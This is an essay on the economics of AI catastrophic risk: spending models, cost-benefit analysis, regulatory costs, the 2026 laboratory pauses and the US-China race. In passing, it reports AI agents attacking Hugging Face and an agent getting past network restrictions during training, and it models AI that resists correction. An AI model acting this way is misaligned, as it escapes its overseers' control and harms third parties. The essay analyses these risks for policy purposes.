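A government can pay to make advanced AI safer even if companies are going to build it whatever economists advise. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, starts with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He concedes that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount, but the example suggests comparing spending with the value of the risk it avoids. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

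Spending can't remove the risk entirely, so Jones has to assume how much it can remove. In his main case, there is a 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove only half of the removable part. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That annual spending is about six times the share of GDP that now goes into data centres.

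The best level of spending to reduce the risk depends heavily on the assumptions, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied them at random, with the initial risk anywhere between zero and 2%. In a revised draft of his *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, the best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year across the simulations. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of them and exactly zero in the other third. These figures don't count future generations. Counting one, as large as the present population, raises the best spending in the main case from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

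The exact percentages are not very reliable, but actual spending seems to be far below nearly all of those above zero. One estimate put worldwide spending on reducing catastrophic risks from AI at around $50 million in 2020. Spending has certainly risen since, but it would need to have grown several thousandfold to reach 1% of American GDP.

### A much stricter answer

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner think society should accept almost no risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), they study AI that does every valuable job better than people and takes over the important decisions. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity or permanently disempowers it.) In their main case, this AI raises annual growth from 1.75% to 30%, people discount the future by 3% a year, and relative risk aversion is 1.5. Under these assumptions, society should build it only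 if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%.

They also consider later disasters, in which an AI starts out with the right goals but goes wrong as circumstances change and resists correction. If extinction were certain to follow, it would have to be at least 196 years away for the growth to be worth having. If the danger kept rising as people consumed more, society should never build such an AI.

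Much of the gap between 0.28% and the higher figures in *The A.I. Dilemma* comes from how the models value life. Jones sets the value of life to match what people pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner instead set well-being at zero when a person consumes the bare minimum for survival. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, as though someone could survive on about a dollar a year. A year of life is then worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Changing only this value to six in their main case raises the tolerable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Their strictest figures are therefore a poor guide to policy.

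The spending result holds up better because it uses logarithmic utility, which makes a year of life worth only about 11 years of consumption. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds because, in an economy growing at 30% a year, they would be only about seven years behind people who gave up nothing.

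### Adopting slowly when mistakes are permanent

In these models, the size of the risk is known, but governments actually learn about a technology while people are already using it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly the economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be disastrous.

In their model, each sector of the economy can keep its old technology or switch to the new one. There is a probability μ that the new technology has a disaster in store. If it does, the disaster arrives at a rate λ per year. A sector that has switched may then find, with probability η, that it can't switch back. A school system might be unable to get rid of a chatbot that turned out to harm learning, for example. A sector should switch only when

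yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × loss if it cannot switch back

Suppose, for illustration, that μ is 20%, λ is 10% and η is 50%. Their product is 1%, so the yearly gain has to exceed 1% of the possible loss. Ten years without a disaster would justify more optimism, lowering μ to about 8%. The gain would then have to exceed only about 0.4% of the loss. Adoption should therefore begin in the sectors where the least can go wrong, and speed up as confidence grows.

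The most surprising result is that a faster-growing technology usually calls for *slower* adoption if the possible damage is large and rises with the technology's power. Faster growth increases the harm the technology could do, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses only a small part of them. Acemoglu and Lensman qualify this, because faster growth also makes the technology more attractive, which can outweigh the need for caution early on. But the result contradicts the common assumption that the greater AI's promise, the more urgent it is to adopt it.

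They also show that unregulated companies will adopt the technology too quickly if other people bear part of the damage. The ideal remedy is a tax that differs by sector. Where that is impractical, a government can keep the technology out of the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen.

The case for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same speed no matter how widely they use the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, they learn less by waiting. The model also leaves out near misses, so a disaster either happens or doesn't. The attack on Hugging Face fell in between, and a sensible planner would have become more cautious after it. The model also subtracts damage from output like any other loss, so it suits cyberattacks and disinformation better than extinction.

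How a government slows adoption also matters. Gans (2024) cites research finding that patenting on medical implants fell 35% after a potential extension of product liability law. Companies may respond to a vague legal threat by abandoning useful work that a clear rule would have allowed.

### Ordinary federal cost-benefit analysis

A government can reach a useful answer without these growth models. American agencies judge safety rules by multiplying the number of deaths a rule would prevent by the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that this standard method justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without considering the interests of future generations.

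About 340 million people live in the United States. If a policy cut each person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage point, it would prevent 340,000 deaths on average. At $13 million each, that is worth

0.001 × 340,000,000 × $13,000,000 ≈ $4.4 trillion

At the lower value of $10 million that Jones uses, the sum would be $3.4 trillion. Spread over ten years, the larger sum is about $440 billion a year, more than four times what Jason Furman estimated the data-centre boom was adding to annual output. The calculation leaves out foreigners, future generations and all damage to property.

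The same reasoning applies to disasters short of extinction. A policy would have the same value if it cut by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that killed one American in ten. The method can also be used in reverse, to find how small a reduction in risk would justify a cheap precaution. A $10 billion programme of testing and defence would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of everyone's death by about one in 440,000.

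This is the inequality Δp × L > C again, with the lives lost as L. C is the cost of the precaution, including any growth it prevents. A ban on advanced AI might well cost more than $4.4 trillion, while a requirement to report accidents would cost very little.

### Objections to the numbers

**Economists invented the probabilities.** Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". Such a model can still be useful for working out how much risk to accept, though not for forecasting that risk. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.12%. Someone who agrees with them can support building advanced AI in every case in the table above, but someone who accepts the AI researchers' median of 10% should support it only if they are unusually tolerant of risk or expect AI to lengthen lives enormously.

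Breaking a probability into steps also makes it easier to criticise. Growiec and Prettner separate the chances that AI able to do all human work arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that they go wrong later and nobody can correct them. Putting all four at 50% gives a total risk of 19%. An official who considers the total negligible can say which step he thinks won't happen, and others can test his reasons.

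**The value of a statistical life may not suit large risks**, because it reflects what people pay to avoid small ones. Someone who would pay $13,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of death usually doesn't have $13 million to avoid certain death. For large risks, the standard figure overstates what people could pay but understates what they would demand as compensation, since few would accept any sum in return for certain death. When a government permits others to impose a risk, compensation is arguably the fairer measure. But a change of 0.1 percentage point is fairly small for each person, so the error in the $4.4 trillion should be modest.

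Extinction poses a harder problem because everyone would die together. An agency's method treats the certain death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance of extinction as equally bad, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. Jones makes the same assumption and notes that many people would disagree. If 10% of people die, the rest can rebuild and have children, but after extinction nobody can. For anyone who cares about that difference, the standard calculation puts too low a value on preventing extinction.

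If trillions of people might live in the future, even a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them seems to justify ruinous sacrifices today. Shulman and Thornley accept that this argument goes too far, and say democratic governments can't base policy on it. Counting only living Americans avoids the problem. Their lives are worth about $4,400 trillion in total by the agencies' method, so a government should pay at most $4.4 million to reduce the chance of losing them all by one in a billion.

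**One objection is that nobody knows whether safety spending would work.** This is right about large, unspecified budgets. Jones finds that the best level of spending falls to zero if money is five times less effective than he assumes in his main case, or if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. Someone who trusts the sceptical forecasters therefore has a reasonable basis for opposing a huge safety programme.

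The 8.1% average from his simulations isn't a recommended budget either, because a government has to choose a single figure without knowing which simulation resembles the real world. If the benefits are averaged over the same assumptions, however, the first dollar spent would still buy several dollars' worth of safety. Governments pay for particular safety measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or testing whether an AI agent can escape containment, and they can judge each by its results. Uncertainty about which measures work is a good reason to spend the first money on evaluating them.

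### The deaths that delay would cause

People can also die because caution delays cures. Those people are already alive, and many know they are ill, whereas the victims of an AI catastrophe are hypothetical.

Under the mortality assumptions in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. Each year of delay would then mean additional deaths equal to roughly 0.5% of the population, or 1.7 million Americans. Leaving aside the extra wealth from AI, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least about half a percentage point.

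Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% today and five years of safety research would halve it. Waiting would then remove five percentage points of risk and do harm equivalent to about two and a half, so it would be right to wait. But if the chance were 1%, the same five years could remove at most one percentage point, and waiting would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Someone who expects great medical progress and thinks the risk is small can therefore have good reason to want AI soon without being indifferent to human life.

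The half-percentage-point figure is probably too high for most real decisions. It depends on cures arriving as soon as society adopts AI, but trials of new medicines take years. It also depends on a delay holding up all medical progress, even work with narrow tools such as AlphaFold. Most of the precautions being discussed in Washington, such as outside audits and accident reports, would delay new models by weeks or months, if at all. To be worthwhile, a three-month delay would need to lower the risk by only about one-eighth of a percentage point, even if AI could halve mortality overnight.

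Deaths from disease make a given risk of extinction more acceptable, because they make the alternative worse, but they don't show that the risk is small. Similarly, a surgeon may advise a dangerous operation for a patient who would otherwise die, though the illness doesn't make the operation any safer.

### Whether any model supports playing down the risk

Most of these models do support one part of the administration's case, that a large enough gain can justify accepting some risk of catastrophe, perhaps a considerable one if AI would greatly lengthen lives. A government that refused to tolerate any risk would be making a mistake that could lead to many deaths.

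The stopping rule can also test whether a government should understate the risk. Suppose the true risk is 2% a year, but officials persuade everyone that it is 1%. With logarithmic utility and 10% growth, society should never run AI at the true risk. Instead it runs AI for 40 years, believing the total risk over that time is 33% when it is actually 55%. Average well-being, counting the chance of extinction, falls from 6 to about 4.5.

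The administration is right that false alarms also do harm. If the true risk is 1% and campaigners persuade everyone that it is 2%, society never starts, and well-being stays at 6 when it could have averaged 6.7. In this example, though, understating the risk does about twice as much harm as exaggerating it, and the ratio is similar if relative risk aversion is 2. In both cases, people are best off knowing the true risk, however large the gain.

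To justify playing down the risks, an economist would need a model in which officials know the true risk and the public would overreact if it knew too. None of the models here includes a public that overreacts. Acemoglu and Lensman come closest, because they let companies make their own decisions. But those companies already adopt a dangerous technology too quickly, because other people bear part of the damage, and official reassurance would give them a reason to adopt it even faster.

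## What caution would cost in growth and in the race with China

The administration's supporters argue that if the United States is cautious, it will lose its gains from AI, its lead over China, or both. Whether they are right depends on the kind of caution. Describing a danger accurately takes a president little time, but halting work on advanced models might hold back a whole industry.

### From plain speaking to a pause

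| Measure | Main cost | Likely delay to new models |
|---|---|---|
| Honest public statements | Possible alarm among investors and voters | None |
| Incident reporting | Staff time and some embarrassment | None |
| Testing before release | Specialists and computing power | Days or weeks |
| Outside audits | Fees, and giving strangers access to trade secrets | Weeks, if a release has to wait for the auditor |
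| Liability for harm | Lawsuits, insurance and products that never appear | Hard to predict |
| A pause | Postponed gains, and perhaps the lead over China | Months or years |

This ranking is a judgement, since nobody has measured these costs side by side. Testing is cheap for the leading companies partly because they already do it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote that it "would be insane" for them not to. Liability is the hardest to rank. It need not cost a careful company much if courts are predictable, but the medical implant research Gans cited suggests that a vague threat of lawsuits can stop useful work.

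The cost of a pause depends on what AI would otherwise have achieved. In the Penn Wharton forecast, AI adds at most about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. If a one-year pause eliminated a full year of that gain, output would end up about 0.2% lower than otherwise, or roughly $70 billion a year. The actual loss would be smaller, because people would keep learning to use existing models. A pause could also end the investment boom, which Furman estimates has raised GDP by 0.6%, including the effect of share prices. But if AI were about to bring growth of 30% a year, a one-year delay would leave output about a fifth lower than it would otherwise have been. A long pause would therefore be ruinously expensive only if AI were about to become extremely powerful, which would also make AI far more dangerous.

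### What the rules cost

The most quoted estimates concern the European Union's AI Act. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation estimated that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a small company with one high-risk system might have to spend up to €400,000. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies. The Center took its inputs from a study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies for the European Commission. That study found that compliance could add up to 17% to the cost of a high-risk system.

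Researchers who had worked on that study objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk uses, such as hiring software, and only to companies that weren't already taking any of the required precautions. They expected high-risk uses to make up 5% to 15% of AI systems. If a tenth of AI spending counted as high-risk, the €31 billion would shrink to about €3 billion.

Both calculations are mainly about ordinary business software, so they have little to do with catastrophic risk. Lawmakers later added separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. These duties apply by default to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which few companies can afford to train.

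The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to even fewer companies, those with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and they risk fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold. It gives companies 72 hours to report and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat offences.

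As a rough calculation, suppose a company needed 100 people to comply, at $500,000 a year each. The figure of 100 is invented and probably generous, since large developers had safety teams before the laws existed. The total would be $50 million a year, which is a tenth of the revenue of a company just above the threshold, but less than a thousandth of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it sold shares to the public in November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Cheap compliance may also exist only on paper. thezvi complained that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a different one as its real policy.

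Illinois has a different kind of law, which took effect in January 2026. It bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring. It applies to employers of almost any size. The industry's complaint about conflicting state laws is strongest for rules like this, because a small firm selling hiring software in 30 states has to find out what each one requires without a legal department. ITIF estimated in 2022 that fifty different state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. ITIF is sympathetic to the industry, and its estimate is about privacy laws rather than AI laws, but differing state rules do burden small firms.

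The laws on catastrophic risk are easier to reconcile. A company that reports an incident within 72 hours meets New York's deadline, and also California's unless lives are in imminent danger. The two laws require some duplicate work, but neither requires anything the other forbids. An administration worried about small businesses could override state rules on everyday uses of AI and leave the catastrophic-risk laws in place, but Trump's order against state laws did not do this.

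### The laboratories' own pauses

The leading companies slowed themselves down in August and September 2026, which gives some direct evidence of what companies lose by pausing. OpenAI was the first, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models that OpenAI meant to release. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

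Customers stayed with OpenAI. By 11 September, Astra had strained the company's computers so much that it stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month service, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). At that point a shortage of chips was limiting sales more than any safety measure was.

Later that month, after an agent got past network restrictions during training, OpenAI also suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. Reported revenue showed no sign of this cost. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion at the end of September, while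 reports in mid-August had put it above $40 billion.

Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August. In the autumn it delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse. It had released two earlier in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.com's *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

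Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay. They had been trading for less than two weeks, so one day's price is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster. METR, which had seen the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks of a year, the company would still advance about 1.8 times as far as it had the year before.

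These pauses were clearly flawed experiments. The companies chose what to stop, they kept selling their existing models, and demand was rising fast for other reasons. A delayed model loses sales during the period when customers would have been buying it, so some of the damage may still be to come. Competitors also kept working, and Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. Even so, two companies stopped some of their most advanced work for weeks with no visible loss of income, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's warning that regulation would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

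### Amodei's plan and its critics

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, therefore asked the whole industry to slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, with the same faults but greater ability, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

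1. Each company gives independent evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees, so that they can check how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anybody can verify them.

Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. He also claimed that the United States could keep its lead under a coordinated slowdown.

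In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned this into five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to improve safety before crossing set capability thresholds, and obey a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety research, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

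If AI ever fully automated its own development, and each new generation took almost no time to build, a 90-day wait would still limit it to about four generations a year. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26. That would give people two weeks to examine each model, but it would do little to stop an intelligence explosion.

Many critics suspect that the plan would protect the companies already leading. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow everyone down. According to Freedom Bunker's paraphrase, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, told his followers that rules written for laboratories with many lawyers would let those laboratories "close the club behind them". He also thought Amodei had said too little about who would control the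 regulators.

This is a good argument against costly licences and against letting rivals make private agreements, but a weaker one against the speed limit. Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a company catching up would not have to wait, and the leader's advantage would shrink. The rule would probably never apply to a start-up like Argil, which makes videos.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that other critics want much stricter limits, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Amodei rejects a ban or a full pause because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. thezvi found no explanation of why Amodei thinks companies can do so. thezvi also wrote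 that the embedded evaluators had not received everything that "employee-like access" implied, since companies have secrets to protect.

Amodei directly opposes the administration on state laws. In passages that thezvi quotes, he wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they have followed every rule.

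### Moving computing power to useful work

Joel Thayer's article in Townhall suggests a way to slow the riskiest research that would also bring benefits. He cites an estimate that frontier developers use less than 40% of their computing power to run models for people. He wants Trump to persuade them to raise that share to at least 75%, and to direct more computing power towards curing cancer. Mark Zuckerberg has already pledged that Meta will devote most of its computing power to serving people. The evaluators that the companies accepted under the Accord could check how they use their computing power.

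If the share of computing power that companies use for research fell from 60% to 25%, they would have 58% less for building new models. That cut would be drastic at today's scale but temporary. If a company then doubled its computing power, it would have the equivalent of half its current total for research, only a sixth less than it uses now.

Thayer exaggerates when he describes everything except customer service as a race towards self-improvement, because the other 60% also goes to ordinary training and safety tests. The boundary is also hard to police, because an AI agent that writes code for its own developer is both a model in use and part of the research. Thayer's hope that more computing power will cure cancer by the end of Trump's term may be too optimistic, since trials on patients still take years. But he works for a think tank that supports the president, and his proposal rests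 on the idea that a company can give up some speed at the frontier and deliver more of AI's benefits sooner.

### How far ahead the United States is

How much speed the country can afford to give up depends on its lead. Stanford University's yearly *AI Index* and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, have both tried to measure it, with results that seem to contradict each other and the president:

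| Estimate | Size of the gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, September 2026 | About a year | He did not say |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | American and Chinese models in general |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 | When each country's models reached the same score on a combined index |
| Stanford, March 2026 | 2.7% | Users' ratings of the best American and Chinese models |
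| Epoch AI, October 2025 | About 3 months | Open-weight models and the best models of any kind |
| AISI, 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks |

Stanford's figure looks tiny because of the scale it is measured on. People compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one, and the top models score around 1,500 points. A gap of 2.7% is therefore about 40 points, which means users prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That difference is small in a typical conversation, but we can infer little from it about long programming projects or cyberattacks, where a small advantage at each step can decide whether a model finishes.

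The lags for open-weight models measure how far open models trail closed ones, not how far China trails the United States. Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, but they may keep better ones private, as American laboratories do. Estimates based on released models therefore don't capture what either side has in its laboratories. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, China may be close behind in model quality but unable to run its models on the same scale as the United States.

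A six-week delay is about a fifth of a seven-month lead. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up roughly 30% to 40% of that lead if it stopped all progress and China didn't wait. In practice it would use up less, because companies could keep selling the new model and doing research with older ones. Reporting an incident would not measurably shorten the lead.

A lead is also worth less if a rival can copy the models behind it. Someone who steals the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, gets years of work at once. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei therefore combines slower development with tighter controls on chips and better protection against theft and unauthorised copying. Anthropic said its six-week delay was partly to secure the new model's weights. Such a delay could preserve more of the lead than it uses up.

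### Why racers cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how a race to build powerful AI affects safety. Chance gives each team a skill level, c, between 0 and μ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for perfect safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds powerful AI first. That AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone, including the winner.

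A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone else's skill, and the best team is ahead of the next by Δ. The follower can overtake only by giving up more than Δ of safety compared with the leader, which would leave its own AI safe with a probability of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). It will hold back as long as

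s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ / e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level no higher than Δ/e. A large lead makes safety possible, which supports the administration's wish for one, but only if the leader uses its lead to take precautions.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to a case in which μ is 4, so that skill matters much more than precautions, and e is 1. It gives the chance of disaster:

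| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own skill | 8% | 33% |
| Everybody's skill | 23% | 45% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer together. Teams that know they are nearly level will drop precautions to get ahead, while teams that don't know how close their rivals are have less reason to think that a little extra recklessness will decide the race. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5, the 23% falls to 12%. If skill matters less, so that μ is only 1, it rises to 67%.

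OpenAI recently began publishing how its models have improved on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and hopes the industry will base shared safety thresholds on it. Such openness about capability makes a race worse in the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, but they assumed that teams cannot make agreements. If companies or countries do agree on a limit, they need to see one another's progress to know whether anyone is cheating. Sharing information about accidents and safety methods, by contrast, can help a rival be careful without revealing how close the race is.

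In the model, winning gives a country no advantage if it cannot control the AI it builds. Suppose the United States has a 50% chance of winning and a 95% chance of controlling its AI if it is careful, and a 70% chance of winning if it rushes. If a Chinese victory were as bad as a catastrophe, rushing would be worthwhile as long as the United States still had more than a 68% chance of controlling its AI. If a safe Chinese victory were half as good as a safe American one, and China had an 80% chance of keeping control, that threshold would rise to 79%.

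Someone who dreads a Chinese victory can therefore rationally accept considerable danger. But they need to know how much rushing reduces the chance of keeping AI under control, and a leader who calls the danger a hoax can't weigh that risk against the risk of a Chinese victory. The case for speed is stronger when the threat is misuse. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports Bessent's argument that American laboratories must stay at the frontier to defend the country against attacks made with Chinese models. A more capable model can find and repair flaws before an attacker exploits them, but that helps only if its owner controls it.

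### What China is doing

China already regulates AI more tightly than the United States in some ways. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Trump's June order rules out compulsory approval of this kind in America. But China's rules are mainly about political control, and a chatbot that avoids forbidden subjects may still help somebody make a weapon. A government-backed framework from 2025 covers loss of control, but it is only guidance. So Chinese companies have stayed close behind American ones while complying with heavy regulation, though not necessarily the kind that would prevent a catastrophe.

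Beijing's cooperation is also uncertain. The state-run Global Times attacked Amodei's September plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The complaint was predictable, since the plan included stricter chip controls.

Even so, the two governments were talking. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026) reported "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during trade talks shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. At that summit, Trump and Xi agreed to start what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (Stan, 2026,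 *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Such a channel might stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other.

Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the US and China would share methods of testing AI and set up a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China still took part, so competition over chips has not yet prevented cooperation on safety.

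In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Xinhua account cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it". He told Fox News afterwards that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Few of the cheaper precautions could plausibly destroy that much value.

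Bessent said the two presidents also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions involving AI. This would go further than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the agreement appears in none of the written statements from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An officer who approved each of a machine's recommendations within seconds would satisfy the agreement as Bessent described it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands.

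## How governments handled earlier risks

The administration claims that reassuring the public protects the economy and that alarm wastes money or kills useful technology. Officials have acted on both beliefs when facing earlier risks. The Covid-19 pandemic, the subprime mortgage crisis, nuclear power and the year 2000 computer problem give some evidence about the results, but the evidence is mixed, and four hand-picked cases can't establish a general rule. How relevant each case is to AI depends on whether the harm could be reversed, whether people could measure the warning signs, and whether officials still had time to change course.

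### Covid-19

On 7 February 2020 Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the new coronavirus spread through the air, was worse than even a severe flu and was "deadly stuff", according to Rev's *Donald Trump & Bob Woodward Covid Conversation Transcript* (2020). Three days later he told supporters in New Hampshire that in theory the virus "miraculously goes away" in warmer weather, and later that month he tweeted that it was "very much under control", as Michigan Public (2020) reported. On 19 March he told Woodward that he had wanted to minimise the danger from the start and that he still liked "playing it down" because he hoped to avoid a panic.

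After the recordings came out that September, the White House press secretary, Kayleigh McEnany, said that Trump had never played down the virus (Good Morning America (2020)). Trump gave a better defence, saying he had been a "cheerleader" trying to keep people calm, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Woodward book* (2020). He was still playing down the virus in the strict sense, because he believed the danger was greater than he told the public. No comparable recording of him talking about AI has come out, so he may believe what he says about it.

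Such reassurance from a president can help protect an economy if government orders or frightening speeches are keeping customers at home, but it can't do much if the disease is. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, lockdown, and diversion*, used phone-location records of visits to 2.25 million American businesses to separate the effect of orders from the effect of fear. Visits were far lower after stay-at-home orders than before, but the virus that prompted the orders was also frightening customers. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore compared similar businesses in the same week and local economy, on opposite sides of a boundary. The Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island had an order, for example, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa never did.

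Visits to businesses fell by about 60% overall, and government orders explained only about 7 percentage points of that. The fall began before most orders took effect and was steeper where more people had died. The busiest businesses lost more than 70% of their visits and the quietest about 45%, which makes sense if people were avoiding crowds. When governments lifted their orders, visits rose by only 6.8%.

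The study counted visits rather than spending, so it missed online sales, and it left out factories. Comparing neighbours also misses any effect an order has on both sides of the boundary, such as alerting people in Iowa that Illinois takes the virus seriously. Caselli, Grigoli and colleagues (2020), economists at the International Monetary Fund, found in data from 128 countries that lockdowns and voluntary caution had reduced activity by roughly similar amounts, with voluntary caution mattering more in rich countries. Even on their figures, a country whose government issued no orders would have lost a lot of business.

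Official statements did have some effect. Goolsbee and Syverson found that declarations of emergency, which restricted customers very little, also reduced visits. In *More than Words*, Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata (2023) found that after Brazil's President Jair Bolsonaro publicly dismissed the risks in March 2020, people in areas that supported him did less social distancing and immediately spent more on their credit cards. An earlier draft (2021) also found that infections, which had been keeping customers away, grew about six days later.

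In *Opinions as Facts*, Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2022) estimated how many deaths such reassurance might cause. They studied the two most popular opinion programmes on Fox News. Tucker Carlson warned about the virus from January, while Sean Hannity ignored it or played it down until early March. The programmes had been very similar before their coverage of the virus diverged, so politics is less likely to explain differences between their audiences. In a survey of 1,045 Fox viewers aged 55 or over, Hannity's viewers reported taking precautions about four days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's about three days earlier.

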